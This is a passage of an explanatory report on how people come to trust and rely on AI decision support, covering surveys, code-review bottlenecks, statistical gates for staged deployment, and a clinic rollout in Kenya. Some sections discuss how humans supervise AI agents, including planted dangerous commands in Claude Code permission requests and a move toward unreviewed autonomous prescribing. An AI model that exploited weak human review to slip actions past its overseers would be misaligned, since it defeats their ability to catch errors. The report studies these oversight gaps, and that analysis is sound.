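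Case studies can't show how common a problem is, but one well-documented case can refute a general claim. The failed launch at Duke shows that staff can abandon a tool for reasons other than its accuracy. With Sepsis Watch, some doctors who doubted an alert still watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner, which shows that people can change their behaviour without trusting the advice.

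Some of the studies are less exposed to the objection than others. The Brisbane interviews began a year before the launch, when nobody knew how it would turn out. *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, a 2026 study, similarly followed a four-year project. In interviews before the launch, radiologists said they wanted to see the tool tested locally before they would trust it, and the project team used such findings in its decisions. Agreement between people with different interests is further evidence. Duke's nurses liked Sepsis Watch much more than the doctors did, but both groups said that calls could come at a bad time.

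The mechanisms probably aren't limited to hospitals, since recruiters and fashion buyers have had similar problems. *In Artificial Intelligence (AI) We (Dis)Trust*, a study of a European airline, found that the choice between automating a task and supporting the people who do it depended both on how well the technology fitted the task and on how staff combined trust in the AI's abilities with distrust of its limits.

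An organisation can test whether a mechanism from a case study also affects its own staff. If duplicate data entry discourages people from using the tool, filling in the form automatically should increase use even though the advice stays the same. If timing is the problem, doctors should dismiss alerts more often when they have already ordered the relevant tests. A hospital could check the second prediction using its existing records, which usually include the time of every order and alert.

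## Surveys and output records from firms

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells advice on workflow redesign, produced much of the evidence for the common claim that companies profit from AI only when they redesign their workflows. Among 25 attributes of organisations in a McKinsey survey published in early 2025, workflow redesign had the strongest correlation with an effect of generative AI on operating profit, according to IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows*. Among respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 21% reported a fundamental redesign of at least some workflows.

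### Redesign and profit

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% attributed some operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier. They classed 92 respondents as high performers for attributing at least 5% of operating profit to AI and calling its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers reported fundamentally redesigning workflows, compared with a quarter of 1,429 other respondents.

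These figures contradict the claim that redesign is necessary. They imply that about 425 respondents reported a fundamental redesign and at least 560 reported some effect on profit. Even if every redesign had affected profit, roughly a quarter of those who reported an effect would still have worked for organisations that hadn't fundamentally redesigned their workflows.

Workflow redesign is clearly associated with high profits from AI. About one in six respondents who reported a redesign were high performers, compared with about one in fifty of the rest. But the profits may have come first, since a company that already earns money from AI can afford to redesign its workflows and has more reason to do so.

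Something else may also have caused both. High performers were twice as likely as others to say that senior leaders were committed to AI, and more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on it. They were twice as likely to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact, and companies that measure the impact are more likely to find one. Balakrishnan, who co-wrote the report, says the high performers' advantage "cannot be reduced to budget", but the comparison doesn't hold spending constant.

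Each respondent answered the questions about both redesign and profit, so people enthusiastic about AI might have exaggerated both. That would create a correlation even if neither affected the other. Hundreds of the respondents were midlevel managers or individual contributors, who may not have known how much profit came from AI.

McKinsey's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its explanation for its figures, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises* reports that Accenture, another consultancy, also says companies' processes are changing too slowly. Gallup, a polling company that also sells workplace advice, puts less emphasis on redesign. In its *AI and Workplace Productivity*, employees report larger productivity gains when AI fits well into existing systems and managers support its use. A company could achieve that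 fit by choosing a tool that suits its current routines.

A company with many similar branches could test the claim properly by giving them all the same AI, redesigning the workflow in a random half, and comparing the two groups' profits a year later.

### Six ways to work with an algorithm

The kind of redesign may matter as well. INSEAD Knowledge's *Better Human-AI Collaboration May Depend on Workflow Design* describes a survey experiment with 257 people, mostly rank-and-file staff at large organisations in India. Researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six imaginary arrangements for working with an algorithm. The arrangements varied in whether the person and the algorithm worked in parallel or one after the other, whether they specialised in different tasks, and which of them made the final decision.

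Respondents rated how clear their own role would be and how much they would trust the algorithm in each arrangement. They expected the clearest role when they worked in parallel with the algorithm on a different task. Their trust was almost the same across arrangements, except that it was lower when the algorithm went first and the person then did much the same task and had the final say. Many of the decision-support systems in earlier sections work roughly this way.

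Some respondents rated a human colleague instead of an algorithm. In the low-trust arrangement, they trusted the human no more than other respondents trusted the algorithm. People may therefore have been reacting to the job of second-guessing someone else's work. A researcher who compared an algorithm in this arrangement with a human colleague in a different one could wrongly conclude that people distrust AI.

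Lower trust isn't necessarily a fault in the arrangement. Being asked to check a colleague's work suggests that the colleague makes mistakes, so a little doubt is reasonable. The imaginary algorithm had no error rate, so no level of trust in it could be right or wrong. A company that took away its operators' final say to improve their trust ratings might lose useful checks.

The result is also uncertain. Each arrangement had about 43 respondents, some of whom rated a human, and INSEAD Knowledge doesn't report how much trust fell. Respondents also didn't have to act on any advice, unlike participants in the experiments on decision order.

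### Twice the code, with less human review

Output records show what people produced rather than what they say about it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within 12 months. The company measured productivity by counting merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the product.

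He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. Output barely changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept growing as they used it more.

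Early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues before they had AI, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated its effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adoption, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The rest of the doubling in output occurred across all developers at once, and the data can't show how much of it came from AI.

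Review then became the bottleneck. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The reported percentages give a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
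| Received no human review | 11 | 99 |
| Received an automated review | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved twice as many without comment as before. If reviewers can't comment on more than about three a month, the company would have needed about three times as many reviewers to keep to its earlier standard.

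Reviewers may approve a change without comment whether or not they read it carefully, so these records don't prove that they relied too much on AI. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went into the product, its author was also no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. He et al. take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that such measures miss slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

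The company also introduced AI reviewers for everyone at around the time it set the target, and late in the study it began letting software approve some changes that a colleague would previously have approved. Automatic approval came after output had risen, so it was probably a response to heavy AI use and not the cause of it. Because everyone got the AI reviewers at the same time, the study can't show how much the reviewers contributed to the doubling.

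The company's output record also does not show whether it made more money. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on its main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times, so the tool's cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. A company could double its output this way and still be among the firms that report no effect on profit.

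He and colleagues recommend that companies plan for code review as carefully as for writing code. They suggest setting targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody has read. Reviewing would then become a larger and more explicit part of experienced developers' jobs. Without this change, a developer whose manager counts only merged changes has little reason to spend an afternoon reviewing a colleague's code.

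### Much more code but few more releases

Similar bottlenecks seem to exist outside this company. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using all the types of tool they studied, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised coding activity by 180%, but the number of projects rose by 50% and the number of software releases by 30%.

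The contrast between the 180% rise in coding activity and the 30% rise in releases is slightly misleading, because only the first figure includes agents that work alone. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood's summary published by MIT Sloan, explains that the researchers didn't estimate these agents' effect on releases because the agents can't release software directly. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than releases.

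Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both carry equal weight, a single stage works like this:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

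Code, human effort and output all start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Any further increase in code would add almost nothing. But once code is this plentiful, 10% more human effort raises output by another 10%. The equal weights on code and human effort are only illustrative, but the example shows why a firm in this position would gain more from additional reviewers than from a faster coding tool.

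Eastwood reports that Demirer advises managers to make teams smaller and move resources to the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining software. Companies could retrain developers for this work or hire new people. They could also keep all their developers and form more teams. The study didn't test any of these options. Smaller teams could make the bottleneck worse if fewer people know the code well enough to review it.

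Human review may not be the only reason releases lagged behind. Each release might contain more changes than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Demand could be another limit, and more reviewers wouldn't help a company with too little demand for its new products. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces examined, but total use of new apps did not.

The software company in He's study got around its bottleneck by having software do much of the reviewing. A company can therefore use less human effort than the model requires if it accepts the risk.

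These results apply only partly to decision support. A coding tool can help a developer decide what to do, but it also produces work that somebody else has to check. A bail risk score informs a decision the judge would have had to make anyway, so it doesn't add decisions. Decision support can create a similar bottleneck when it generates extra alerts, as it did for some hospital staff. Whether the extra work is code or alerts, the organisation has to find time to check it or decide what people can leave unchecked.

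### Why stated trust is a poor guide to reliance

In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it every day, according to the Gallup article *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026). Gallup's February figures were 50% and 13%.

Frequency of use doesn't show how much people rely on AI's advice. Gallup found in another survey that the most common uses are writing, editing and searching, so a daily user may never receive a recommendation about a particular case. Heavy use is also concentrated among a few people. In *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey by Northeastern University researchers, 9% of workers accounted for more than half of all the hours that workers said AI saved them.

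Asking people whether they trust AI doesn't solve the problem, because a single rating measures a general attitude and reliance varies from case to case. The two operators in the opening example of 1,000 cases might both report 90% trust in the system, even though one uses its advice far better than the other.

General opinions about AI are even less informative. Southern (2026) reports in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* that about half of US adults use chatbots, although more of them expect AI to harm society than to help it. These answers are compatible, because someone can worry about AI's effect on society and still find it useful for writing an email.

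Workload and incentives also affect reliance without changing trust. A reviewer with twice as many pull requests may approve one quickly despite doubts. Similarly, NaviHealth's case managers had reason to follow predictions they didn't believe.

People are also poor at predicting what they or their organisations will do. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Less experienced participants in the think-aloud study tended to overestimate how closely they would supervise the AI agent. In Anthropic's trial, analysts' trust in AI didn't reliably predict how much the agent influenced them.

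A company can learn more by asking staff how often they think the system is right about particular kinds of case, then comparing their answers with the system's actual accuracy and the override log. Matching answers to the log by team instead of by name would make it easier for staff to answer honestly. If staff correctly say that the system is often wrong about a certain kind of case but usually accept its advice on those cases, the cause is more likely to be workload, targets or blame than ignorance of the system's limits.

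## How staged deployment works and how trust changes with use

Staff need experience with a system before they can say which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Staged deployment gives them that experience while limiting the harm from mistakes. A full sequence could have five stages, separated by gates.

| Stage | What it can measure | What it can't measure | What a gate could require |
|---|---|---|---|
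| Tests on past cases | Accuracy where the outcome is known, including on rare cases | Faults in live data, or how operators respond | A maximum failure rate for each important type of case |
| Shadow mode | Accuracy on live cases, number of alerts, operators' unaided decisions | How operators respond | Reliable inputs, and a system that is usually right when it disagrees with operators |
| Advice to a small group | Whether operators follow right and wrong advice, and how long they take | Rare failures, or how less willing colleagues would respond | Better decisions than a comparison group, with limits on over-reliance and under-reliance |
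| Advice to everyone | Rarer failures, differences between sites, changes over months | What staff would decide unaided, unless some still work without advice | Results that last and that hold at every site |
| Action without prior approval, for chosen case types | Results of the system's own decisions | Which errors an operator would have caught | Separate evidence for each case type, a way to reverse mistakes, and regular audits |

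### Tests on past cases

An organisation can easily test the system on past cases, and can select as many rare ones as its records contain. But the records may not show what would have happened under a different decision, just as they didn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

An AI system can also score well on average and still behave strangely. Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, trained an AI agent in a simulation to operate a small satellite. The agent could let the satellite drift, turn its solar panels towards the sun, or slow the spinning wheels that control its direction. They kept the version with the highest average score, then tested it at different battery charges and wheel speeds. Its choices looked random, even in extreme conditions where the right action was obvious. After more training in a harsher simulation,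 it mostly let the satellite drift whatever the conditions.

Operators can easily understand this kind of test because they know that a satellite with an almost flat battery should face the sun. A first gate could therefore include obvious cases chosen by operators as well as a required level of accuracy.

### How many cases a gate needs

Suppose a gate requires no failures in 300 cases. If the system fails on each case with probability p, its chance of getting through all 300 is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

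(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

An organisation that sees no failures in about 300 cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate upper bound. Lijo's figure of 352 error-free audits comes from the same formula. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a failure.

Many good systems would fail this gate:

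| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 300 cases |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

A system with a failure rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard but would fail the gate almost four times out of five. A larger test makes this less likely. Allowing up to five failures in about 1,050 cases gives the same 1% bound, and this system would pass it 57% of the time. The organisation has to choose the number of cases and allowed failures in advance. If a team fixes each failure and retests on the same 300 cases, a perfect score no longer supports the 1% bound.

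The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and representative of future ones. If the 300 cases come from 30 patients, and the system gets either all or none of a patient's cases right, the test has only 30 independent cases and the upper bound is 9.5%.

Rare types of case need their own samples. If one patient in 50 is on dialysis, 300 ordinary cases will include about six such patients. Even if the system has no failures in those six cases, its failure rate for dialysis patients could still be as high as 39%. Collecting 300 dialysis patients would take about 15,000 ordinary cases, so a hospital would do better to search its records for them.

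Testing many types separately also makes it more likely that one that fails too often will pass by luck. If ten types each had a true failure rate of 1%, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed the 300-case gate. An organisation might therefore set a stricter limit for types where a failure could kill someone.

### When one right answer isn't enough

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so a system that gets a case right once may get it wrong the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in 136 groups of four closely related versions. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used these answers to estimate how often the model would get all four versions in a group right on four tries each.

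The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers right for only 85.8% of the groups. The gap was wider for some other models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 91.2% on single tries and 63.0% when all 16 answers had to be right.

Any model's score will fall when it has to be right 16 times in a row. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

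Consistent errors are easier to deal with than intermittent ones, because a test will find them and operators can learn to expect them. A system that fails only occasionally on the same case may pass a single test and then fail in use.

The results also suggest that operators will find it hard to learn which kinds of case a model gets wrong. A model that failed on one version of a question was only slightly more likely to fail on the others. When one of the 12 best models got any of a question's four versions wrong, it usually got only one wrong. An operator who has seen a system handle three similar cases correctly therefore can't be sure it will get a fourth right.

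The researchers chose questions that at least one model had failed, so these failure rates are probably higher than in everyday work. The method would still be useful at a gate, where an organisation could run each case several times, with small changes, and count it as a failure if any answer is wrong. Running 300 cases four times each still gives only 300 independent cases, so the upper bound stays at 1%.

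### Shadow mode

Shadow mode can reveal faults that testing on past cases doesn't. After the satellite's launch, Whitney and Melville found that their software was putting data in the wrong columns, so the agent received wheel speeds in place of other data. Some units also differed from those in the simulation. These faults couldn't endanger the satellite, because the agent's choices were only logged. But to save bandwidth, the team at first sent back little besides those choices, and struggled to match them to the conditions on board. A shadow log needs to include the system's inputs as well as its output.

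Shadow mode also shows what operators decide without advice. Suppose operators and the system handle the same 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and disagree on 80. Reviewers later find that the system was right in 50 of these and the operators in 30. Operators would have made 20 more correct decisions if they had always followed the system, 50 more if they had followed it only when it was right, and 30 fewer if they had followed it only when it was wrong. Shadow mode can't show where in this range the effect of giving operators the advice would fall. Reviewers should also check some of the other 920 cases, because the operators and the system may have made the same mistakes.

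Operators don't see the system's output in shadow mode, so they gain no experience of using it. They may start the next stage with only a manager's assurance that the system did well. An organisation could prepare them with practice cases from the shadow log. Operators would give their own answer, see what the system recommended, decide whether to change their answer, and then learn the outcome. They should practise on cases their colleagues handled, since they might remember how their own turned out.

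Penda Health, whose rollout in Kenya is described in the next section, also used a shadow mode. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) uses the term differently, for a pilot in which security analysts see the AI's output. That would count here as advice to a small group.

### Advice to a small group, then to everyone

Once operators see the system's advice, an organisation can measure how much they rely on it, provided it records at least some of their judgements before they see the advice. Over-reliance is hard to measure precisely when the system is accurate, because operators see few wrong recommendations. If 20 operators each handle 100 cases and the system is wrong 1% of the time, they will see about 20 wrong recommendations in total. If they accept eight of these, the estimated rate of over-reliance is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly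 be anywhere from 19% to 64%.

Planting errors in practice cases can provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study that used this method with 1,053 paid testers. Claude Code, a coding agent, normally asks for permission before it runs a command. During each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing many of these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review them badly.

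The first group to receive advice may be unusually enthusiastic or get extra help. At the Brisbane hospital, the four radiologists who tried the tool early liked it, but the wider rollout produced many complaints. Choosing the group at random would give a better idea of how other staff will respond.

A wider launch brings in more cases, including more of the rare ones. If 300 operators each handle 100 cases, a type that occurs once in 1,000 cases will come up about 30 times. But once everyone has the advice, the organisation loses its comparison group. To keep one for a while, it could withhold the advice from some teams or introduce the advice to teams in random order. It should also decide before the launch what results would make it return to an earlier stage, because staff will find a system harder to give up once they have organised their work around it.

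### Acting without prior approval

Utah has begun a staged programme that could end with an AI system acting by itself. In January 2026 the state announced that a system made by Doctronic would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

Accounts of the programme's safeguards differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that doctors would review the AI's output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reports that they would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then 10% of later ones. If doctors found no errors in 250 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%. Under the plan Fortune describes,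 they could establish this bound for every category, but 250 patients overall might include only a few who take the less common drugs.

A gate also needs a limit on errors, not just a number of reviews. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the doctors worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Some disagreements may be over matters that wouldn't harm a patient, but if one in nine reflected a real error, 1% of the recommended renewals would be wrong.

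Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every renewal and the company expected to move to full automation soon. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had asked the state to halt the programme. The licensing board's head said they had learned about it from the news. The programme's five-member oversight board was made up of AI specialists and included no doctors. Staged deployment therefore raises the question of who has the right to set each gate and decide whether the system has passed it.

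Audits catch few errors once approval is no longer required. If 1% of 10,000 renewals are wrong, reviewing a random 10% will find about ten of the 100 errors. The sample helps estimate the error rate, but the other 90 errors may go unnoticed until a pharmacist or patient spots them. This stage therefore best suits decisions that people can reverse before harm occurs.

### Proposed plans and tested ones

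Many published plans for staged deployment have been only partly tested. Whitney and Melville proposed six phases for satellites and carried out the first four, which covered simulation, explaining the agent's behaviour, and checking its connections on the ground and in orbit. The last two, in which operators would start to rely on the agent, remain future work. Operators would approve each action in the fifth phase and approve types of action in advance in the sixth. The agent also reached orbit without learning to respond sensibly to a low battery. That was safe because it couldn't issue commands, but without firm requirements for moving between stages, a poor system could keep advancing.

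De La Cruz and colleagues propose five stages for AI that helps analysts search security data, starting with synthetic data and ending with coding agents that suggest changes for people to review. A review board would decide when to advance and stop the project if, for example, audit records were missing or the organisation couldn't undo the deployment. The list of stages specifies kinds of evidence, such as analysts' ratings and the cost of searches, but not how good the results must be. De La Cruz and colleagues say they have not shown any benefit in real operations.

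A Swedish group of companies, public agencies and research institutes developed a more general plan through interviews and workshops. In *AI Application Operations*, Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) recommend setting thresholds before each step from proof of concept to full rollout. They treat these thresholds as provisional, since an organisation can confirm a system's value only in real use. Allowing for revision is sensible, but a team eager to launch could use it as an excuse to lower the thresholds. Requiring someone outside the project to approve any change would reduce this risk.

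None of these plans has been compared with introducing the same system all at once. Staging clearly limits how much harm a bad system can do early on, but the plans provide no evidence that it improves calibration.

### Fighter pilots and a system that rarely acts

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control of an F-16 fighter, without the pilot's approval, when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force introduced it to the fleet in September 2014 after decades of development, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. The system shows how people come to trust automation they seldom see in action, though it isn't decision support.

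Researchers who studied test pilots before the launch found that the pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of nuisance activations, in which the system takes over when the pilot is in no danger. In an online survey of 142 operational pilots soon after the launch, trust was related to the pilots' own characteristics, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

A single survey can't show whether the pilots' trust grew with use or whether it matched the system's reliability. Reliance is also harder to measure than with decision support, because the pilot receives no recommendation to accept or reject. Over-reliance might mean flying closer to the ground because the pilot expects the system to prevent a crash.

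A pilot may go years without needing the system, so most of their trust has to come from test results, training and colleagues' stories. But if nuisance activations are common, they will make up most of the pilot's direct experience with the system. The same is true of any tool for rare emergencies, and a longer rollout would do little to help. Simulated emergencies could give operators more relevant experience.

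### How users of Claude Code changed their supervision

Usage data from Claude Code shows how people supervise an AI agent as they gain experience. Users can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking, and they can interrupt it at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared users at different levels of experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
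|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when they wanted to change something. Anthropic interprets the additional interruptions as a sign that these users were still actively monitoring the agent.

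This is evidence of a change in supervision, but not of calibrated trust. Suppose ten turns in 100 go wrong. One user interrupts nine of those ten, while another interrupts nine turns that were going well. Only the first is good at spotting errors, but the data doesn't distinguish between them because both interrupt 9% of turns.

Interruptions might also rise without any improvement in users' judgement. Users who turn on automatic approval can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission, so they have to interrupt instead. Many interruptions also have little to do with errors. In 17% of them the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

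The comparison may also partly reflect who kept using the product, since people who reached 750 sessions probably liked it more from the start than those who gave up after ten. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some users may simply have taken time to find the setting they preferred.

Anthropic's figures for its own employees are more informative because they include the agent's success rate. Between August and December 2025, that rate doubled on the employees' hardest tasks, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people supervising a system less as it improves, but it doesn't show whether they intervened in the right places.

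Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests to carry out individual actions but reject 39% of its plans. Operators might therefore review more carefully if an organisation asks them to approve a plan rather than every step.

### What can spoil calibration

Long runs of success can make operators less attentive. A system that fails on 1% of cases has a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right, so an operator who sees such a run could easily conclude that the system almost never fails. Operators can reasonably trust a system more after it does well, but if they stop looking, they won't notice if it gets worse. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Testers who received that many requests may have differed from the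 rest, so repetition might not explain the whole drop.

Delayed feedback makes it hard for operators to learn when a system is wrong. The Colorado tool predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, so a six-month pilot would end before staff knew most of the outcomes. Feedback can also be uneven. A doctor may recognise a false alarm within minutes but never hear about a patient whom the system missed and another hospital treated. The doctor might then think that the system raises too many alarms when it raises too few. An organisation can postpone a gate until it has enough outcomes, and ask experts to review cases in the meantime.

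Updating a model can make what operators have learned about it out of date. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed that a more accurate model can make a team less accurate if it introduces errors where users have learned to trust it. For example, suppose 100 cases include ten of an unusual type that the old model always gets wrong. Operators have learned to decide these ten themselves and get eight right. They accept the model's advice on the other 90.

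| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the ten unusual cases | 0 | 10 |
| Right on the 90 ordinary cases | 90 | 84 |
| Model alone | 90 | 94 |
| Operators with their old habits | 98 | 92 |

The new model is four points more accurate, but operators do six points worse with it because they ignore its advice where it has improved and accept its new mistakes. The update would pass a deployment check based only on the model's overall accuracy.

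Organisations that buy access to a model may not control when it changes. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of the models for choosing their questions, but by the time they ran their final tests, requests for it were going to its successor. Changing a model's settings can matter as much as changing its version. When they reduced the reasoning effort of another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, from high to low, the share of question groups with all 16 answers right fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. After a change of either kind, an organisation could rerun its past cases, tell operators which types of case the system now handles worse, and return it to shadow mode if the differences are large.

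Operators may also lose the skills they need to question the advice or work without it. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in about 28% of patients before its introduction and about 22% afterwards. This could mean the doctors had come to depend on the AI. But the study wasn't a randomised trial, so changes in patients or workload might explain some of the decline.

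### A trial that could measure change over time

Simply comparing staff who receive advice with staff who don't would miss many of these changes. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. They propose randomly assigning operators to four kinds of schedule. Some operators always receive advice, some never do, some start at different times and some stop at different times.

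Suppose that such a trial finds these results in week 12:

| Operators | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had advice | 80% |
| Received it for the first time this week | 88% |
| Have had it since week 1 | 84% |
| Had it since week 1 but lost it this week | 76% |

The trial can then separate four effects:

- The *immediate effect* of receiving advice for the first time is 88 − 80 = +8 points.
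- The *habituation effect* of having used it for weeks is 84 − 88 = −4 points.
- The *global effect* of always having advice is 84 − 80 = +4 points, the sum of the first two.
- The *skilling effect*, which compares people who have just lost the advice with people who never had it, is 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A trial with only the "always" and "never" groups would show a benefit of four points, but not that half of the initial benefit had disappeared or that staff had become worse at working alone. Those two declines would be a reason to add refresher training or regular practice without the system.

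Another common design shows advice in randomly chosen cases, so every operator works both with and without it. This needs fewer people, but operators who see advice half the time never get as used to it as those who always have it. Suppose constant advice would eventually make operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with a system that is right in 90% of cases with two possible answers. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, this raises accuracy by 16 points, because most of the extra advice they follow is right. In the long run, a trial that showed advice in half the cases would miss eight of those 16 points.

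In simulations of the same model, the staggered design needed at least 175 operators to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomising each case did, even when habituation was strong. When habituation was weak, it needed more than 3,600. Few organisations have that many people making the same kind of decision, though several hospitals could run a trial together. A smaller staggered trial may still be worthwhile, because randomising each case can't separate out the habituation and skilling effects without further assumptions.

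The design assumes that the system doesn't change, that it recommends a single action, and that operators don't influence one another. An organisation could freeze the model's version during the trial and put everyone at a site on the same schedule, so that operators on different schedules don't share their experiences. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models fit the design poorly, because these models produce long answers that depend on the user's questions and may adapt to the user.

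A team-by-team rollout already provides staggered starts if the organisation chooses the order at random. The organisation would also have to report results separately for right and wrong advice to find out whether trust becomes better calibrated, because overall accuracy can hide changes in how staff respond to each. Staggered stops are harder to arrange, since staff may object to losing a tool that protects patients. The organisation could instead test staff members' unaided skills on recorded cases every few months.

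## A staged rollout in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, introduced an AI tool called AI Consult in stages between February 2024 and July 2025. Clinical officers see most of its patients. They have three years of training and a one-year internship, and they often work without a doctor to consult.

Penda had already added simpler decision support to its records software in 2019 and 2020, in the form of reminders about common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose within a year from 40%, the national baseline, to over 90%, though Penda was also running other quality programmes. The reminders covered few conditions, so Penda turned to a language model for the others.

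### A tool that clinicians had to ask

With version 1 of AI Consult, a clinician pressed a button during a visit, chose a type of feedback and read the model's comments. Korom and colleagues say that clinicians used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical.

Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use of the tool rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024, averaging 21.7%. They counted every visit, including dental and laboratory visits where staff hardly used the tool, and use was still growing when their data ended. The higher figure of 60% may therefore describe a later month or a narrower set of visits.

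Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed 42 staff. Some feared at first that the tool would replace them, but their confidence grew with training and colleagues' support. Many clinicians asked for advice mainly when a case seemed complex. This is a weakness of any tool that gives advice only on request, because a clinician who mistakes a serious illness for a cold has no reason to ask.

Clinicians gave a thumbs up to 99.5% of the responses they rated, but they didn't necessarily use the advice they asked for. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had requested the most detailed feedback. In 62% of those visits, the feedback led the clinician to change nothing in the notes.

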